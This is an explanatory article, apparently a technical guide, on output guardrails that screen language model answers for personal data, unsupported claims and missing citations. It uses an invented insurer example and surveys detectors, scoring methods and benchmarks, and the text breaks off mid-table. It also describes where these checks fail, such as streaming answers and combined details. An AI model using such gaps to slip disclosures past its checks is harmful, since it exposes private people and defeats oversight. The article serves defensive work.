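# Checking language model answers for personal data, unsupported claims and missing citations

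## What an output check is and where it sits

An output check, also called an output guardrail, is a program that inspects a language model's answer before the user receives it. It can pass the answer, change it or block it. Companies use output checks in products such as customer-service assistants and internal search tools, where no employee reads the model's answers before they go out. Some checks screen for insults or dangerous instructions. Three other kinds flag personal data, claims that the answer's sources do not support, and claims that lack a needed citation.

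Personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII), is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one. A source is a document or record that the system gives the model to answer from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches sources for each question and the model answers from them. A claim is a single statement in an answer that a reader could check on its own.

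### One request from question to answer

A chatbot for customer queries is the first of three use cases in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barbera, 2025), written for the European Data Protection Board. Suppose an insurer runs a RAG assistant of this kind, and a customer writes that a pipe has burst at home and asks what the policy covers. The app can add facts to the message, such as which account is logged in. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Uber, where the front end can attach user and session details, and a first check reads the request and either blocks it or sends it on.

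The assistant then searches the insurer's records and finds two that match. The people and figures are invented.

- Source 1, the policy terms: burst pipes are covered up to 5,000 euros, and claims must be filed within 30 days.
- Source 2, a note from a claims file: another customer, Lena Vogt, reported a burst pipe on 3 March. Her telephone number is 030 23125 014.

The model receives the question and both sources and writes an answer of four sentences, with its citations in parentheses:

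- (a) Burst pipes are covered up to 5,000 euros (Source 1).
- (b) You have 60 days to file.
- (c) Lena Vogt reported the same problem on 3 March and her number is 030 23125 014 (Source 2).
- (d) Pipes over 20 years old are excluded (Source 1).

The output check runs at this point, on the finished draft. If it passes the draft unchanged, the customer reads all four sentences, including the one with a stranger's telephone number.

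Many systems also have checks at other points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks at five points: the user's input, the retrieved passages, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools and the answer. The railway engineering assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) has two checks. The first rejects a question if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. The second compares the finished answer with the same passages. The first can stop a question the passages are unlikely to answer before the model writes anything, but only the second can catch what the model adds on its own, because those additions appear only in the answer.

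Checking an answer before the user sees it makes the user wait longer. Pal and colleagues wanted a verdict in under 100 milliseconds, so they chose a model with a median time of 95 milliseconds over one that wrongly approved fewer bad requests but took 150. Many assistants also display an answer as the model writes it, so a check can hold back little of it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, its manual for a commercial support check, that with streaming, an irrelevant response can reach the user and be marked as irrelevant only after all of it has been sent.

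### What the check receives and returns

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) formally defines an output guardrail as a function that takes the user's question *x* and the model's answer *y* and returns a label of 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Strictly, it returns a probability for each label, because the guardrail is itself a language model and may label the same inputs differently each time.

A check can recognise an insult from the question and answer alone, but a support check also needs the sources. "You have 60 days to file" in sentence (b) is an ordinary thing for an insurer to write, and the error shows only when it is compared with the 30 days in Source 1. The AWS check takes the question, answer and sources and returns two scores, one for how well the answer agrees with the source and one for how relevant it is to the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score, such as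 0.7, and decides whether the system blocks an answer that falls below it or only reports the result.

Text that a developer marks as source material skips AWS's other filters, including the one for sensitive information, unless the developer marks it for those filters too. For the insurer, this means that Source 2 would by default go to the model unchecked, and the personal-data filter would first check Lena Vogt's number in the finished answer.

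Some checks depend on who is asking. Sentence (c) is a disclosure because its reader is another customer. The same sentence would be proper if the question had come from Lena Vogt or the employee handling her claim. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which the propriety of a disclosure depends on five things: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A program can often work out the type of information from the text of an answer, and sometimes the person it is about. The recipient's identity has to come from the login, because anybody can type "I am Lena Vogt" into a chat window. Red Hat, the software company, applies the same principle to the tools that a model calls. It says "the model is never the authority", so the tools should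 verify authorization independently.

A check can return a yes or no, a score, or a list of spans, which are stretches of text with a marked start and end. The form of the result limits what the system can do next. *RAGOps* (2025) describes output checks that can reject an answer or modify it, for instance by removing sensitive content. Red Hat's list of possible responses also includes rerouting a request and asking for confirmation. A system needs spans to cut the name and the number from sentence (c) and keep the rest of the answer. With only a single score for the whole answer, it would have to withhold everything, including the correct sentence (a).

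### Where the personal data comes from

Personal data can enter an answer from retrieved records, from the conversation or from the model's training data. Mireshghallah and Li divide the data in these systems similarly, into retrieved data, user interactions and public training text.

The number in sentence (c) came from retrieval. The search found a record containing it, and the model copied it. Repeating data from the conversation is often harmless, as when the assistant tells a customer their own policy number. But some assistants keep a memory of earlier chats, and Mireshghallah and Li point out that one with a voice mode might speak private details aloud in a public place, where other people could hear them.

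Training data is the least visible source of personal data in an answer, because no document in the system contains the item. Models memorise parts of their training text. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including actors, politicians and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. The model returned an exact birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%.

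Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have overstated this risk. They believe that text appearing fewer than four times in a model's initial training data poses no significant privacy danger, and that later training on smaller collections, which may include users' own data, is more worrying. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an actor's birthday appears on many web pages, while a policyholder's telephone number appears on few or none.

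Private people do get hurt, though. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. Gizmodo (2026) relays a similar story from MIT Technology Review about a software developer in Israel. The presumed source is training data, but an assistant with web search might have found such a number on a page.

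Comparing the answer with the model's input helps to tell these origins apart. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) distinguish memorised training data from supplied context (the retrieved passages, the retained conversation history and the current prompt). They tried to extract real contact details from three models trained on a public archive of emails from the company Enron, and they counted a detail as a leak from training only if it was absent from the model's input at that turn. Between 29% and 53% of the raw matches were already in that input and would otherwise have been wrongly attributed to the models' memory.

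An operator can run the same comparison on a flagged answer. Lena Vogt's number appears in Source 2, so the search needs fixing, because it should not have returned another customer's file. If a number appears nowhere in the input, the model probably either memorized it or made up a number that happens to belong to somebody.

### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is supported if it follows from the sources, whether or not the sources are true. Suppose that Source 1 is last year's edition of the policy and that the insurer has since cut the limit to 3,000 euros. Sentence (a) is then false, but a support check should still pass it because it reports its source accurately. If the new policy also extends the deadline to 60 days, sentence (b) happens to be true, and the check should still flag it because the only available source gives 30.

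Under AWS's definition, an answer passes the check if it is "factually accurate based on the source", and any new information counts against it. An answer can take a figure from the source and still make an unsupported claim. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's list of fees gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge.

The usefulness of a support check therefore depends largely on how well the documents behind it are maintained. The check does address an error that costs companies money. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for them. Sentence (d) is one such invention, because Source 1 contains nothing about the age of pipes. A customer with old plumbing who believed the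 sentence might never file a claim.

The four sentences come out differently under each check:

| Sentence | Discloses personal data | Supported by the sources | Carries a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) 5,000 euro limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| (b) 60 days to file | No | No | No |
| (c) Lena Vogt's report and number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Exclusion of old pipes | No | No | Yes |

Each check catches faults that the others miss. Sentence (c) repeats Source 2 accurately and cites the right record, so a support check would pass it, and a more accurate support check would pass it with more confidence. Only a check for personal data would catch it. That check would miss the faults in (b) and (d), which name nobody. A check for missing citations would also pass (d), because the sentence has a citation, and its fault can be found only by comparing it with Source 1. If the model had left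 the citation off sentence (a), only the citation check would have flagged it, because the sentence is harmless and faithful to its source.

### How to measure a check

A check can miss a real problem or flag a harmless item, and a single accuracy percentage does not distinguish between these errors. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 sentences from the insurer's assistant disclose personal data.

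| | Disclose personal data | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the check flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems: 40 of 60, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

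F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which here gives 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a check cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything. On these sentences, that policy would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 0.10.

Most checks compute a score and flag the text when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless text. If a lower setting flagged 48 of the 50 disclosures and 120 harmless sentences, recall would rise to 96%, precision would fall to 29% and the false positive rate would reach 12.6%. Support scores like those of AWS work the other way. A high score means a well-supported answer, so the check flags answers below the threshold, and raising the threshold makes it stricter.

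Precision also depends on how common the problem is. Pal and colleagues tested a guardrail that blocks messages outside an assistant's assigned job, using a set in which more than two in five messages should be blocked. The best version missed 4.7% of those and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones, giving a precision of about 95%. If the error rates stayed the same in a service where only one message in a hundred should be blocked, the guardrail would correctly block 95 of every 10,000 messages and wrongly block 356, and its precision would be 21%.

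## How detectors find personal data

A check for personal data has to find the personal details in an answer, such as the name and telephone number in sentence (c), and then decide whether the reader may see them. Most detectors do only the first step. They take a text and return spans, each with a category such as "telephone number" and usually a score. The oldest detectors use hand-written rules, and most newer ones are small models trained on labelled examples.

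### Pattern rules and checksums

Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, relies heavily on rules. A rule starts with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text such as "five digits in a row". Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* contains a 2019 log for a message in which Bart Simpson gives a credit card number and a phone number. The card pattern matches four groups of digits with optional spaces or hyphens between them. Many other long numbers fit that pattern, so the match alone scored only 0.3. The log records the word "credit" nearby and a valid checksum as supporting evidence, and the final score was 1.0.

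A checksum is a calculation that a correctly formed number passes and most random numbers fail. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum, which the Python library Accelerated Data Science implements in a few lines. The checksum doubles every second digit from right to left, starting with the second-to-last. If doubling gives a two-digit result, it adds those two digits together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. The number passes if the sum of all the resulting digits, including those that weren't doubled, is a multiple of ten.

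| | 4111 1111 1111 1111 | 1234 5678 9012 3456 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits to double | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1, 3, 5 |
| After doubling | 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 (sum 22) | 2, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 1 (sum 32) |
| Digits left alone | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (sum 8) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, 2, 4, 6 (sum 32) |
| Total | 30 | 64 |
| Result | Valid | Invalid |

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of ten, so one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the check. A card number with a single wrong digit always fails.

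The code reproduced in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* runs the checksum as soon as the pattern matches. If the number passes, Presidio sets the score to 1.0. Otherwise it discards the match before checking the surrounding words, so "my credit card number is 1234 5678 9012 3456" produces no flag. The word "credit" would also add nothing to the score for Bart Simpson's card number, because the checksum alone raises it to the maximum. However, the 2019 log lists that word as the source of the whole 0.7 increase.

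Context words matter more for patterns that have no checksum. Simpson's phone number started with a score of 0.5 and rose to 0.85 because "phone" came before it. Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial on context words, uses US zip codes, whose pattern matches essentially any five digits and starts with a score of 0.01. If "zip" or "zipcode" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. The application can also supply a context word that is not in the text, such as the name of the text's database column. Presidio's default minimum score is zero, so an operator who never sets a threshold gets every five-digit number back as a possible zip code.

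According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the default matching compares single words, so a phrase such as "policy number" cannot serve as context unless a developer writes a replacement matcher.

Detectors can score the same evidence differently. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule in the company's data loss prevention software. The rule requires a number to match the pattern and pass the checksum, but gives that combination a confidence of only 65. The confidence rises to 85 if a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters. An order number that happens to pass the Luhn test, with no such keyword or date nearby, would score 65 under Microsoft's rule and get the maximum score from Presidio.

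People's names follow no fixed pattern. Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* states that word lists and regular expressions cannot find many kinds of personal data, and Presidio uses a trained language-processing model for names. Telephone numbers follow patterns that vary by country. The US pattern in the 2019 log requires three digits, a separator, three digits, an optional separator and four digits. Lena Vogt's number, 030 23125 014, would not match because its digits are in groups of three, five and three. Presidio now adds custom logic for telephone numbers, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

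### Why Cisco flags an invalid card number

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector that should treat the two numbers in the table the other way round. Under its written definition of a card number, the detector should ignore "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" and flag "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456". Presidio's card rule would flag the order number with a full score and discard the card number.

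The detector flags numbers before their validity is checked, partly for practical reasons. Rules about valid numbers differ between countries and change over time, and an ordinary program can apply them more reliably after detection than a trained model can during it. Flagging first also preserves cases that an operator may want to see, such as partly masked numbers. Under the definition, the last four digits of a card count if the text identifies them as such, but they cannot pass the checksum for a full card number. A card number with one miscopied digit would also fail, even though it reveals the other fifteen.

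A later step can run the Luhn test on a flagged number and drop the flag, but it can't recover a number that the detector discarded. Flagging numbers without the test causes some false alarms over made-up numbers, which often appear in instructions for filling in forms.

The Cisco detector needs more context for some categories than for others. It recognises an email address by its format alone, but it counts a string of digits as a bank account number only if the text mentions banking, payments or something similar.

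### Tagging every word

OpenAI's Privacy Filter finds names and numbers with a single trained model. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, explain that it began as a text generator, a smaller relative of the company's open gpt-oss models. The developers replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that labels each token (a word or a piece of one). They also changed the model to use the text on both sides of a token. A text generator uses only earlier text, but in "030 23125 014 is my home number" the clue that the digits are a phone number comes after them. At each layer, the model uses up to 128 tokens on either side of a token.

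The labels cover eight categories:

- the name of a private person, including usernames that identify someone
- an address associated with a private person
- an email address for personal communication, or one that identifies a private person
- a phone number associated with a private person
- a web or IP address that identifies a private person or has a private audience
- a date that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth
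- an account number, including card and bank account numbers
- a secret, such as a password or an API key, which is a code that gives a program access to a service

Placeholders fall outside these definitions. A sample API key in a manual is not a secret, and by the same logic 1234-5678-9012-3456 on a specimen form is probably not an account number. So one company's design may well flag that number while the other's does not.

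Each category label comes in four versions, which show where a span starts and ends: B for the token that begins a span, I for one inside it, E for the one that ends it and S for a span of a single token. Without these versions, if an answer listed two names in a row, such as "Lena Vogt Jonas Beck", four identical labels could mean one person or several. Eight categories with four versions each make 32 classes, and O, for text outside any span, brings the total to 33.

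Suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. The correct tags for a short sentence are then:

| Call | Lena | Vogt | on | 030 | 23125 | 014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | B-person | E-person | O | B-phone | I-phone | E-phone |

If the sentence gave only her first name, "Lena" would get S-person.

The model produces 33 scores for each token. The simplest method, taking the highest score for each token, can give nonsense, as these invented scores for the telephone number show. The table leaves out the other seven categories.

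| Token | O | B-phone | I-phone | E-phone | S-phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 030 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 23125 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 014 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token gives B, O, E, in which the number begins, breaks off and ends without resuming. Privacy Filter avoids this by using a Viterbi decoder, which scores whole sequences and considers only legal ones. In a legal sequence, B must be followed by I or E, and E may come only after B or I. B, I, E scores 3.0 + 1.5 + 3.0 = 7.5, and no other legal sequence scores more than 4.0, so the decoder returns the complete number as one span.

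Even the seven-word sentence above has more than 42 billion possible tag sequences, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi method instead works through the text from left to right. For each tag that the current token could have, it keeps only the highest-scoring legal sequence ending in that tag, because a lower-scoring one ending in the same tag can never overtake it later. At "23125", for example, it keeps B, I with 4.5 points and O, O with 3.0. After the final token, these scores become 7.5 and 4.0.

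The decoder also has six adjustable biases that make particular steps between tags, such as staying outside a span or entering one, more or less likely. According to Software Mansion's *Interface*, developer documentation for running Privacy Filter, the decoder adds the corresponding bias to a sequence's score each time the sequence takes that step, and all six biases are zero by default.

Two more sentences, with invented scores, show the effect of changing the entry bias. In "Ask May about the claim", May is a policyholder, and the word scores 2.0 for O and 1.5 for S-person. In "Cover starts in May", it is a month and scores 2.0 for O and 1.2 for S-person. With every bias at zero, the decoder flags neither and misses the policyholder's name. An entry bias of 0.6 raises the S-person scores to 2.1 and 1.8, so the decoder flags only the name, and recall improves. An entry bias of 1.0 raises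 them to 2.5 and 2.2, so the decoder also flags the month, and precision falls.

Real scores seldom separate so neatly. De Bourcy and colleagues describe how an operator can raise recall by discouraging long stretches of O and encouraging spans to start and continue, which also makes the spans longer. The opposite settings favour precision.

These controls change how readily the model flags text, but not what each category covers. An insurer that wanted to flag claim numbers separately from bank accounts would have to train the model further on its own examples.

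### Detectors that take category names as input

GLiNER, a family of small models, avoids this retraining by taking the category names as part of the input. In an example from *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026), the program passes the model the text "Email john.smith@acme.com or call +1 415 555 0199", a list of three categories (email, phone number and person) and a threshold of 0.5. If the operator adds a fourth category to the list, the same model looks for that as well. The operator can also add a description in ordinary language to a category.

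The original GLiNER scores candidate spans of text against descriptions of the categories (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026, *GLiNER Guard*). "Call Lena Vogt on 030 23125 014" contains 28 possible spans, from single words to the whole sentence, so three categories give 84 span-category pairs to score. "Lena Vogt" should score high for person, and "Vogt on" should score low for every category.

The standard version reads the category names and the text together, so each can influence how the model interprets the other. It has to process the names again with every text, which takes more work as the list grows. Minko and colleagues also built a version that processes the names and text separately and then compares the results. This lets an operator with a fixed list process the names once and store them, but the model can no longer use the names and text to interpret each other.

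GLiNER2-PII was trained on 42 categories, which are much finer than Privacy Filter's eight. It has separate categories for document, transaction and expiry dates, so an insurer could search for dates of birth and ignore policy expiry dates. One span can also lie inside another. For example, a web address may contain an access token, and the operator can then hide either the whole address or only the token.

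A model that accepts any category name may not recognise every category equally well. Hsu and Berlin tested GLiNER models only with names that the models' documentation or training data supported. The full system built by Minko and colleagues uses their own model mainly to find names and addresses, and rules to find telephone, card and tax numbers. It also merges spans, because the models often return a street and a city separately where a person would see one address.

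### A filter for the whole text

The Cisco detector has 141 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion. The Cisco detector looks for twelve kinds of identifier, including card, telephone, passport and tax numbers, but it doesn't look for people's names. In sentence (c), it could find the telephone number, but the operator would need another detector to find "Lena Vogt".

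Two classifiers take the model's representation of the text as input. The first scores each category of personal data on whether it appears anywhere in the text. The second scores every token for every category, and neighbouring tokens that score above the threshold for the same category form a span. The detector keeps a span only if the first classifier also flagged its category.

Hsu and Berlin believe it is easier to recognise that a text contains a card number than to mark exactly where the number starts and ends. They used a whole-text classifier, which makes the easier judgement, to filter the token classifier's results, so they could lower the token threshold and recover more spans. Suppose the token threshold is 0.3 and the digits in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" score 0.4 as a card number. The token classifier would flag the digits, but the whole-text classifier should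 find no card number in the sentence, so the detector would drop the span.

The filter keeps or removes all spans in a category together. If an answer contains both a real card number and an order number of the same shape, the whole-text classifier correctly reports a card number, and the filter may also keep the order number's span. It is worse if the whole-text classifier misses the card number, because the detector then loses every card span in the answer.

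A US Social Security number can also serve as a tax number. The Cisco detector can mark it as both because it scores each category separately. This is an advantage over Privacy Filter, which gives each token only one tag.

Its training data came from 77 public datasets that were labeled inconsistently. For example, a company's telephone number or the last four digits of a card number was labeled as personal data in some datasets but not in others. Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition of each category and used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to relabel all of the data, about 1.12 million examples, according to those definitions.

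### Asking a language model

An operator could also give the answer to a large language model and ask it to list the personal data. The model needs no special training, and the instructions can include subtle distinctions. But the model returns text, and the system needs the position of each item in the answer. If the model lists "+49 30 23125014" and the answer contains "030 23125 014", a search for the listed string finds nothing to remove. If it lists the name "May" and the word occurs twice, the search finds both places, and one could be the month.

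De Bourcy and colleagues had large models label some of Privacy Filter's training data in two formats. One was a structured list with the start and end of each span, and the other marked the spans inside the text. A program can easily check the list by comparing each item with the characters at its stated positions, and the marked text by removing the marks and confirming that the result is identical to the original text.

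In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of questions containing personal details. They had a language model paraphrase each text, then searched the new version for every labelled detail. When the exact string was missing, they asked a language model for the closest matching span and updated the label. An output check could do the same, but near matches need care because a span that is two digits short would leave those digits visible.

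Ponomarenko and colleagues rule out commercial models for detecting personal data, because sending the data to an outside company partly defeats the purpose of protecting it. They trained small models to run locally instead. If an insurer's assistant already runs on an outside company's model, sending the answer back to that company for checking adds less risk than sending it to a new one.

### Whether this reader may see the detail

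None of these detectors determines whether "030 23125 014" is allowed in this answer. For each span, Privacy Filter outputs a category, a position, the text and a placeholder that could replace it. The output doesn't show whose number it is or who will read it. De Bourcy and colleagues leave what to do with a span to the surrounding system, and Hsu and Berlin likewise expect the application to decide which identifiers matter.

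Detectors differ on whether to flag public contact details. The Cisco detector deliberately includes organisations' telephone numbers, so it would flag an answer that gives a customer the number of an insurer's claims hotline. Privacy Filter's telephone number category covers only numbers associated with private persons. OpenAI has also tuned an internal version of Privacy Filter with separate labels for private and public details, so that an official state residence counts as a public address. Hsu and Berlin argue for flagging broadly, because an operator can then change its policy without retraining the detector.

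The broad approach is manageable for an insurer, because it knows its own numbers and can list them. Presidio accepts an allow list and drops any match that appears on it. In exact mode the strings must be identical, so a hotline number listed with spaces is still flagged if the model writes it with hyphens. A pattern can cover both formats. A list also settles cases that the wording of an answer cannot, such as when a self-employed plumber uses one mobile number for both business and private calls.

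To check whether a number in an answer belongs to the user, the system can look up the logged-in customer's record, convert both numbers to digits in the same national format and compare them. If they match, the insurer would be giving customers their own information, which is usually fine. A full card number may be an exception, since somebody else could be looking at the screen.

This comparison works for telephone numbers and addresses. It is harder for a statement such as "the policyholder has diabetes", where the system has to work out which policyholder is meant. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes this task in its test, which requires a model to find each personal detail, name its type and link it to the right person. Its most crowded texts mention seven or eight people on average and contain about 51 personal details.

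A detector can also check whether the question requires a personal detail. Ponomarenko and colleagues give the example of a warehouse supervisor with back pain who lives in Springfield, has two children and asks how to be less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain affect the advice, so a filter can remove the town and the children before the question goes to an outside model. Their annotators labeled a detail 1 if a correct answer to the question would be impossible or extremely difficult without it, and 0 otherwise. In their dataset, 56% of health details met that standard, but only 1% of names and practically no identifying codes did.

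Shen and colleagues define the task similarly, as finding the smallest set of details needed to answer. Both projects filter what a user sends to a model. An output check would apply the same idea to the model's answer, but it would also need to check permission, because anyone can make a detail relevant by asking for it. If a customer asks "What is Lena Vogt's number?", the answer requires the number, but the customer has no right to it. The system therefore has to establish what the reader may see first, and can then use relevance to leave out permitted details that the reader does not need.

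Personal data is hardest to detect when a detector would flag no single detail, but the details together identify someone. Suppose an answer mentions that a dentist in the village of Altfeld reported a burst pipe to her insurer in March. In this invented example, the insurer has 60 customers who are dentists, 400 customers in Altfeld and 90 who reported burst pipes that month. Only one customer fits all three descriptions, and anyone in the village could probably name her.

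The answer discloses personal data about her without containing her name, number or address. Privacy Filter is likely to pass it, since it is trained to often leave in details that aren't strongly linked to a particular person. Ponomarenko and colleagues label occupations and health conditions, but they judge each one separately. An insurer could count how many of its customers fit all the details in an answer and hold back any answer that fits fewer than, say, ten. It would first have to turn the answer into a database query, and the count wouldn't account for what the reader already knows. The count would also have to include details from earlier answers in the conversation, because a user can collect the facts one at a time.

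Sentence (c) is easier. When another customer asks what the policy covers, the system should withhold the name and the number, since neither is on the insurer's list of public contacts. The rest of the sentence would still report that somebody had the same problem on 3 March, and a neighbour who saw the plumber's van might connect that with Vogt. The answer doesn't need this information either, so the system can omit the whole sentence.

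When Vogt is logged in and asks the same question, both details match her record, so the system may show them. She does not need her telephone number to learn what her policy covers, so the assistant could reasonably leave it out. If she asks which number the insurer has on file, the answer has to contain it, and a check that removed every telephone number would prevent the assistant from answering.

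## How accurate personal-data detectors are

A system can decide whether a reader may see a telephone number only if the detector has found it. Published accuracy figures vary widely, even for a single detector. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has received F1 scores below 0.05 on some tests and above 0.95 on others.

The highest scores come from OpenAI's own tests, in which De Bourcy and colleagues ran the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages, and on SPY, a set of medical and legal questions. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports the filter's results on 32 test sets, including SPY and 2,000 examples from a dataset in the PII-Masking-300k collection. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares the filter with four other detectors on a new benchmark in 25 languages.

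| Test | What counts as correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI's test | Each token | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI's test | Exact span | – | – | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, independent test | Exact span | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| SPY, OpenAI's test | Each token | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY medical, independent test | Exact span | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
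| REDACT | Overlapping span | – | – | 0.512 |
| REDACT | Exact span | – | – | 0.171 |

The scores differ because the tests use different scoring rules, different kinds of text and different definitions of personal data.

### Scoring by token or by span

Suppose a detector reads "Call Lena Vogt on 030 23125 014", finds the whole name, but cuts the telephone number short at "030 23125". If every word is one token, the same result gets three different scores:

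| What counts as correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each token | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 |
| Exact span | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping span | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

The right score to use depends on what the system does with flagged text. If it blocks any answer that contains a stranger's number, the detector only needs to flag a span that overlaps the number. If it deletes only the flagged text, a partial match still leaves "014" visible to the customer.

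Privacy Filter's F1 on PII-Masking-300k falls by only three points when scoring changes from tokens to exact spans. On CredData, a collection of program code containing passwords and keys, it falls from 0.842 to 0.617 because Privacy Filter often finds a password but marks its start or end incorrectly. The drop on REDACT is even larger, probably partly because REDACT labels a person's name three times, as a full name, a given name and a family name, while Privacy Filter can give each token only one tag.

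Differences in scoring don't explain the low results on SPY, though. With token scoring on both sets, the filter's F1 is 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.545 on SPY.

OpenAI also cleaned the PII-Masking-300k labels before computing the 0.960. De Bourcy and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to review text that the filter flagged but the dataset did not label. It classified about 10,000 of these spans as genuine personal data, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. No longer counting those spans as errors raised the token F1 to 0.974. This kind of review can only raise the score, because it does not cover personal data that both the labels and the filter missed.

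### What counts as personal data

SPY labels only information about the person who wrote the question. If somebody asks about a sister's prescription and gives her name, SPY counts a flag on the name as an error. About two in three flags on medical questions counted as errors (a precision of 0.324), but some of them may have marked other people's personal data. An insurer's output check needs nearly the opposite rule, because the worst disclosures are about people other than the customer.

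De Bourcy and colleagues also trained Privacy Filter further on SPY's own examples. With 1% of the training data, the token F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879, and with 10% it reached 0.962. Evidently the filter could handle medical and legal questions once it had been trained on what is labelled as personal data in SPY. Extra training doesn't always help this much. Uppala trained a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on all the available SPY medical examples and got a span F1 of only 0.477.

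Accuracy also depends on the kind of text and the kind of personal detail. On English customer-support messages, the closest of Uppala's tests to an insurer's assistant, Privacy Filter had an overall F1 of 0.596. It scored 0.975 on email addresses and 0.920 on telephone numbers, but 0.394 on names and 0.304 on addresses. On English financial documents its recall was 0.490, partly because it missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which fall outside its eight categories.

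Forms are also difficult. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) tested the filter on 100 synthetic tax forms, payslips, bank statements and similar documents, written for six countries in five languages and made with the document generator that OpenAI supplies with the filter. The F1 was 0.587, and 24.9% of the true personal details were still in the text after the spans the filter flagged were removed.

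A third set of results on SPY is lower still. Zaratiana and colleagues tested detectors on 100 medical and 100 legal documents, requiring both the exact span and the right category. Privacy Filter scored 0.386 on the medical documents and 0.360 on the legal ones. Their own GLiNER2-PII scored highest of the five detectors, with 0.467 and 0.475. It found about 70% of the labelled items, but only about 35% of its flags were correct. In many of its errors, it labelled organisations, products or ordinary nouns as people's names.

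A test's definition of personal data can lower scores much further. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and tested eight detectors on 1,398 of the resulting texts. The best detector, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.1385. But 873 of the 3,383 labels in the test mark items from company accounts, such as revenue and assets, which don't identify anyone. A detector that missed only these items would have a recall of 74%. The "person" label also covers gender, height and eye colour. An insurer could learn very little from that score about whether Presidio would catch a customer's telephone number.

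### Five detectors in 25 languages

Vats and colleagues built REDACT to find out which kinds of personal data each detector misses. It contains 13,427 synthetic records with 324,078 labelled items of 51 types, in 25 languages and nine scripts. A language model wrote the records to specifications that varied nine settings, including language, subject, format and length. Covering every combination would have required almost 10.9 million records, so the researchers planned to include every pair of values at least once, such as Hindi with a chat transcript. After quality checks, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

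They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. Two were general language models, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, which received instructions but no special training.

| Detector | F1, overlapping span | F1, exact span | Recall on the most sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
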